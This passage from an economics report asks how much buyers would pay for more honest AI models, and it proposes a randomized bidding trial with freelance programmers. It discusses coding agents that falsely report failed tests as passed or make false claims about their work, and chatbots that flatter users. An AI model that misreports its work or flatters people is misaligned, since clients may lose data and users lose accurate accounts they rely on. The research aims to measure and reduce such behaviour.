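Converting that figure into money gives an implausible answer. In the same regression, a device that cost €112.70 more sold 27% less. Using the formula for willingness to pay from market shares, the extra 1.5 points would be worth

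€112.70 × log(1.56) / −log(0.73) = €159.

The average device cost only €179, and most product pages contained little information about security. The regression probably underestimates how much buyers dislike high prices, because expensive devices are better in other ways. Manufacturers that take security seriously may also make products that people like for other reasons. Before Vetrivel and colleagues controlled for other factors, the correlation between sales and the security rating was only 0.05.

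Prices followed security much less closely than they followed visible quality. Price had a correlation of 0.09 with the security rating, which was not statistically significant, and 0.44 with the device's overall rating. The pattern was more extreme in Gandal's spreadsheet data, since they did not include reliability at all.

Devices with complete information about how long they would receive updates sold 69% more at the Dutch shop, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The information was also not very reliable. For all 18 devices with complete dates on both that shop's website and Amazon's Dutch site, the dates differed.

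### Paying for Linux when nearly the same code is free

Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an operating system for company servers, comes closest to allowing the comparison that AI lacks. Much of its code is open source, so other groups can use it to build nearly the same system and give it away. CentOS Linux did this for many years, and AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux began doing so in 2021. A company can therefore choose between two systems that do almost the same work, but only Red Hat's comes with its supplier's promise of support.

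In the early 2020s, these were the list prices for a year's use on a server with up to two processors.

| Option | Price | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Free rebuild | $0 | Updates and help from volunteers |
| Red Hat, self-support | $349 | Red Hat's updates and online documents |
| Red Hat, standard | $799 | Help from Red Hat's staff in business hours |
| Red Hat, premium | $1,299 | Help at any hour with the most serious problems |

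The last two steps give a fairly clear list price for support, at $450 for help in business hours and another $500 for help at any hour. The first $349 is harder to interpret. Red Hat also offered management tools, many years of security fixes and some legal protection. Many makers of databases and other business software would support their products only on certified systems, so a company might have to pay for Red Hat even if it thought the free version was just as safe.

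Many companies thought the package was worth paying for. Red Hat's revenue was about $3.4 billion in the year before IBM bought it in 2019, mostly from subscriptions to this and other products based on open-source code. We can't tell from that total how much they paid for security alone.

The free versions have also become less similar to Red Hat's. In 2023, Red Hat stopped releasing its exact source code to the public, and AlmaLinux then aimed for compatibility instead of an identical copy. A buyer who chooses Red Hat today may be paying partly to avoid small differences between the two.

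A researcher could learn more from how a single company uses both. Suppose it pays $799 a year for each of 100 servers that its customers rely on, and uses a free rebuild on 400 test servers. The subscription must be worth at least $799 a year to the company on each of the first 100 servers and less than that on each test server. The buyer and most of the code are the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from how much damage a failure would do. A researcher could similarly compare the agent a company chooses for unattended work with the one it chooses for prototypes.

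However, Red Hat sells a promise to fix problems, and its code is not necessarily more reliable than a free copy. The closest equivalent in AI would be paying extra to get the same agent from a company that takes responsibility for the agent's mistakes. This might happen when several hosts sell the same open-weight model. A buyer could value that promise highly without caring whether the agent was honest.

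### How far the comparison goes

In the shopping and label experiments, people paid more, or said they would, when they saw a rating while choosing. But people don't always pay more for a quality they can see. Android users could see what data an app would use before installing it, and most still chose free apps.

The size of the premium depends heavily on the range of prices buyers are offered. In the shopping experiment, the most private shops charged 3% to 10% more, and the average premium was 4%. In the label experiment, people could give up as much as 75% of the device's price, and the premium for the best label over no label was 56%. People may care more about devices in their homes, but the different price ranges could explain much of the gap. Neither percentage reliably predicts what people would pay for an honest AI model.

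None of these studies compares what companies and consumers would pay for the same improvement. Sellers' prices suggest that companies will pay more. When Microsoft stopped free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it charged businesses $61 per computer for the first year of extra security updates and consumers $30. Consumers could also get the updates free, for example by backing up their settings to Microsoft's cloud. Red Hat lets individuals use its operating system free on up to 16 machines. Companies usually have more to lose from a failure, but these prices reflect what sellers think each group will accept, so they may not match what security is worth to either.

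Honesty also differs from security because many people enjoy undeserved praise from a chatbot, while nobody enjoys having their credit card details stolen. Privacy is a slightly closer parallel, since many participants in the smart-device study liked having a device use their data to personalise its service, and some would pay more for that.

People may also avoid an honest agent because it is less convenient. Participants in the same study knew that a password plus a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, was safer than a password alone, but they would not pay more for it because it was a nuisance. An agent that stops to admit every uncertainty could be a nuisance too. Buyers might pay to learn that a test had failed but still not want to read warnings about tests that had passed.

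## Testing the value of honesty with real prices

Nobody appears to have sold two versions of an AI model that differ mainly in honesty and recorded what people paid. Economists have used real payments to value many other things, from water filters to social media. Their methods would work for honesty too, if a researcher could supply both versions.

### Offers and bids at random prices

The simplest method is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The researcher picks a price at random for each person, who buys at that price or goes without. Because the prices are random, people offered a low price are on average no more eager to buy than people offered a high one, which can't be assumed with market shares. If 60% of people buy an ordinary agent at $10 a week and 60% buy a more honest one at $14, the extra honesty is worth about $4 a week to people who are only just willing to buy at these prices.

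A researcher can ask for bids to get an exact amount instead of a yes or no, as Fu and Hanaki did for help from the AI detector. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a rule for such bids in 1964, under which people buy at a randomly drawn price if they bid at least that much.

The bid determines whether someone buys but not the price they pay, so their best bid is what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a week with an honest agent at $6 does best by bidding $6.

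| Bid | If the price is $5 | If the price is $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Cannot buy, and misses a gain of $1 | Cannot buy |
| $6 | Buys, and gains $1 | Cannot buy |
| $8 | Buys, and gains $1 | Buys, and loses $1 |

Small bidding mistakes cost participants little, so they have little reason to think hard about a difference of a dollar or two. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, someone who bids $8 for something worth $6 to them loses money only when the price falls between $6 and $8. That happens a fifth of the time and costs $1 on average, so the expected loss is 20 cents.

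Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, compared bidding with fixed-price offers by selling water filters to 1,265 people in northern Ghana. About half made bids, and the rest were offered a filter at 2, 4 or 6 cedis (about $1.40 to $4.30). Demand was lower among the bidders, by 18 percentage points at 2 cedis, 16 at 4 and 10 at 6. Bids would have had to be about 1 cedi higher to match demand under the offers, which is a large gap given that the median bid was 2.5 cedis.

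The gap was largest among the most risk-averse people. It almost vanished among those whose young children had recently had diarrhoea, perhaps because they had more at stake and took the bidding more seriously. The bids still predicted whether someone else would accept an offer about as well as other people's responses to offers did (76% correct against 74%).

A trial comparing two AI versions needs only the difference between bids, so much of this bias would cancel out if it affected both equally. Practice also helps people understand the rule. Before selling the filter, Berry and colleagues had each bidder bid for a bar of soap, asked whether they would still want to buy it for slightly more than their bid, and let them revise.

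### What people would need to give up AI

When people already have a service, researchers can offer to pay them to stop using it. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), participants chose, for each cash amount on a list, whether to keep Instagram or deactivate it for a month. The researchers randomly selected one respondent in 150 and one row of the list, and paid that person for following through. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,844 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave the site for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to do it and verified that they had. Researchers can do the same with AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), the treatment group could earn an $80 bonus by giving it up.

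The best-known estimates of what AI is worth come from surveys that use hypothetical offers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who used AI, 1,491 in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person was asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The offers were not binding, so nobody had to give up AI and nobody was paid the sum.

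The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × log(offer)))).

The median valuation is exp(−α / β), the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the integral of the probability of refusing over offers from $0 to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
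| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Value to all users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row multiplies the mean by the number of users and by twelve. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a survey from July 2026, which put the total at $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, but individual valuations had fallen slightly.

About 12% refused even $500, and counting each of them at $500 adds $60 to the mean, nearly half of the March figure. Half of users would apparently have given up AI for a month for less than $12. Some of these answers might change if the money were real, although *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* reports that the method gave results consistent with experiments in which people really had to give up Facebook.

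The survey asks about giving up every AI tool at once, so these amounts measure the value of having AI over having none and don't by themselves show how much users value honesty. Someone who would need $124.50 to go without their present assistant might need $130 to go without a more honest one, or only $110 if they enjoy flattery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but this isn't evidence that the three are equally good, because respondents would have had to give up all of them.

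A researcher could give two groups different versions of a service and compare how much each group would have to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) did this with Facebook in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Facebook had removed advertisements from the feeds of a random subset of users. Even with real incentives and 53,083 users, the researchers found no significant difference in the payment required by users who saw advertisements and those who did not. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

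People differ so much in how they value a whole service that a small difference between two versions is hard to detect. Bids for one assistant should vary less, because someone who doesn't buy it can still use another.

### Separating preference, inertia and mistaken beliefs

People may pay for a product because they prefer it, because they never think about switching, or because they are wrong about the alternatives. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to separate these reasons in the choice between Google and Bing. The analysis covers 1,461 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to different treatments.

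| Treatment | Bing's share of searches in later weeks |
|---|---|
| Asked to choose a search engine and shown how to set it | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose again | 22% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left alone | About 40% |

People had to choose, so inertia could not keep them with Google, and the 2.5% is the share who preferred Bing based on what they believed about it. Trying Bing raised that share to 22%. Two-thirds of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and more than half said they had got used to it.

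People who switched for two days had also tried Bing, but nobody asked them to choose again. Much of the further rise to 40% is therefore due to inertia, and 42% of those who kept using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Some of the rise may have another cause, because more people accepted the two-day offer (81%) than accepted $10 for two weeks (58%).

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of demand, in which 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, although switching takes almost no effort. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks if they had not yet tried it, and $2.99 if they had. Many users were so close to indifferent between the search engines that this 21-cent drop changed their choice. Likewise, if an AI gained a lot of market share after becoming more honest,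 users might still be willing to pay very little for that honesty.

The experiment also tested whether people use a product less when it secretly gets worse. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Those who had accepted the offer rated Bing's quality 0.37 points lower, on a scale from −2 to 2, than people who saw the normal order. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from no fall to a fall of 9 points.

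### What would differ for AI assistants

Zou similarly asks whether people rely on an AI assistant because it suits them best or because they are locked in. A researcher could test this with the same treatments. Some people would choose between two assistants at once, some would choose again after using the alternative, and some would have a subscription that renewed unless they cancelled it.

The researcher would also need to record which tasks people give to each assistant, because AI users divide their work among products more than searchers do. Google users in the search experiment made 98% of their searches on Google. Active AI users in Awan and colleagues' survey used an average of 2.83 platforms.

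Trying an assistant also does less to correct users' mistaken beliefs about it than trying a search engine does, because users often can't tell how honest the assistant is. The researcher therefore has to tell them.

People may not change what they pay for AI even when they become more pessimistic about its effects. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents bid, with real stakes, for a three-month AI subscription worth $60 for their teenage children. Some parents read that students who had studied with AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills (by 0.44 standard deviations), but their bids hardly changed. However, 57% of them would prefer a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of other parents.

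The parents seem to have bid partly to keep their children from falling behind, since bids rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%. A freelance programmer might similarly dislike a fast but dishonest agent but buy it anyway because all their rivals use it.

### A proposed trial

The trial proposed here would recruit freelance programmers who pay for their own AI tools, so that the person who buys the agent also uses it and bears most of the harm from a false report.

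Researchers would randomly give each participant one of two versions of the same coding agent. One would be the product as currently sold, and the other would have extra training or instructions to admit failures and say what it had not checked. The trial would go ahead only if the two versions passed hidden tests on nearly the same share of tasks, for example within one percentage point, and worked at about the same speed.

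| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | Participants practise the bidding rule, then bid for six weeks with an agent whose version they don't know. One in twenty, drawn by lot, has to honour the bid. The others get the agent free. |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Participants use the agent for their own work. Researchers record how much they use it and how long they spend checking. An independent auditor checks a random sample of the agent's reports. |
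| End of week 6 | Half of the people with each version see audited records of false claims and false success reports for both versions. Everyone estimates how often their agent misreports, and earns a bonus for accuracy. |
| Second purchase | Everyone bids for four more weeks with the version they have been using. Every bid is binding, and the subscription does not renew. |

An audited record might show that, out of 1,000 tasks, the current version made a false claim about its work in 60 and reported success on 40 that had failed. The figures for the more honest version might be 15 and 5.

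The second purchase matters because people who bid before using a product can badly misjudge its value. In Ghana, nearly every household was willing to pay something for a water filter. A year later, the filter had, on average, increased diarrhoea among children in households that had bid less than the median, possibly because families became less careful in other ways.

Suppose the average bids at the end were as follows.

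| Version | Bid per week without the record | Bid per week after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|
| Current | $5.00 | $4.20 |
| More honest | $5.10 | $5.70 |

Users who had only their own experience would pay $0.10 a week more for the honest version, while users who knew the audited facts would pay $1.50 more. Published audits could therefore raise what a developer can charge for honesty by up to $1.40 a week.

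If the record changed people's estimates of misreporting but not their bids, something other than a lack of information would be keeping the premium low. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered experiment, collects the same two measures on a smaller scale. Participants count objects with and without an AI's help, estimate its accuracy for a reward, and bid for access to it after using it.

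### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)².

If weekly bids have a standard deviation of $2.50, detecting a $0.50 difference requires 15.68 × 5² = 392 people per group. The standard deviation is assumed, but reasonable for bids like the hypothetical ones in *PRISM-X*, which averaged $2.96 a week.

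| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| $1.00 a week in bids | 98 |
| $0.50 a week in bids | 392 |
| $0.25 a week in bids | 1,568 |
| 5 percentage points in the share who buy, near 50% | 1,568 |
| 1.5 percentage points in the share who buy, near 50% | About 17,400 |

The proposed trial has four groups, so it would need 1,568 people to detect a $0.50 premium both with and without the audited record. If 16% dropped out, as in the three-week experiment with sycophantic assistants, it would have to recruit about 1,870, plus a few more to replace those who had to honour their first bids. Testing whether the record changes the premium by $0.50 would take twice as many people, because the test compares two estimated premiums, each with its own error.

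Controlling for participants' first bids can reduce the required sample sizes, since those bids show who was keen on such agents from the start. If first and second bids had a correlation of 0.6, this would cut the requirement from 392 to about 250 participants per group.

The 1.5-point difference is the fall in demand that Conlon and Schwardmann found when they made a chatbot more sycophantic. Detecting it requires a huge sample mainly because it is so small. If bids follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2.50, a 1.5-point change in the share who buy corresponds to only about 9 cents a week. Take-it-or-leave-it offers near the median price could detect the $0.50 difference with about 620 people per group. This makes them less efficient than bids, but they are still practical and are easier to understand.

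The formula depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the difference. A trial with companies would also need 392 companies per group to detect a premium of $10 a week if their bids had a standard deviation of $50, but recruiting that many would be much harder.

### The ethics of supplying a less honest version

The search researchers made Bing's results worse without telling the users affected, in an experiment that an MIT ethics committee had approved. A badly ordered page of results usually wastes a few seconds, but if an agent falsely reports that all tests passed, a client who never agreed to join the experiment could lose data. Researchers should therefore not train an agent to be less honest than the ones already on sale and give it to people for real work.

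The proposed trial only improves on the current product, so nobody gets a worse agent than they could already buy. However, it measures only what people would pay for more honesty, not what they would pay to avoid losing some. If the current product is already fairly honest, the difference will also be small, and halving the difference quadruples the sample size needed to detect it.

This design would probably still understate what honesty is worth. The auditor would discover false reports before the participants do, and would have to warn them at once about any that could cause serious damage, which would prevent some of the worst failures. Participants should also know from the start that the agent may misreport its work, which could make them check it more than ordinary customers do.

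After the second purchase, the researchers should show everyone the audited records and let buyers of the current version switch to the more honest one for free. They could not announce this offer beforehand, because people would then bid partly for the chance to switch.
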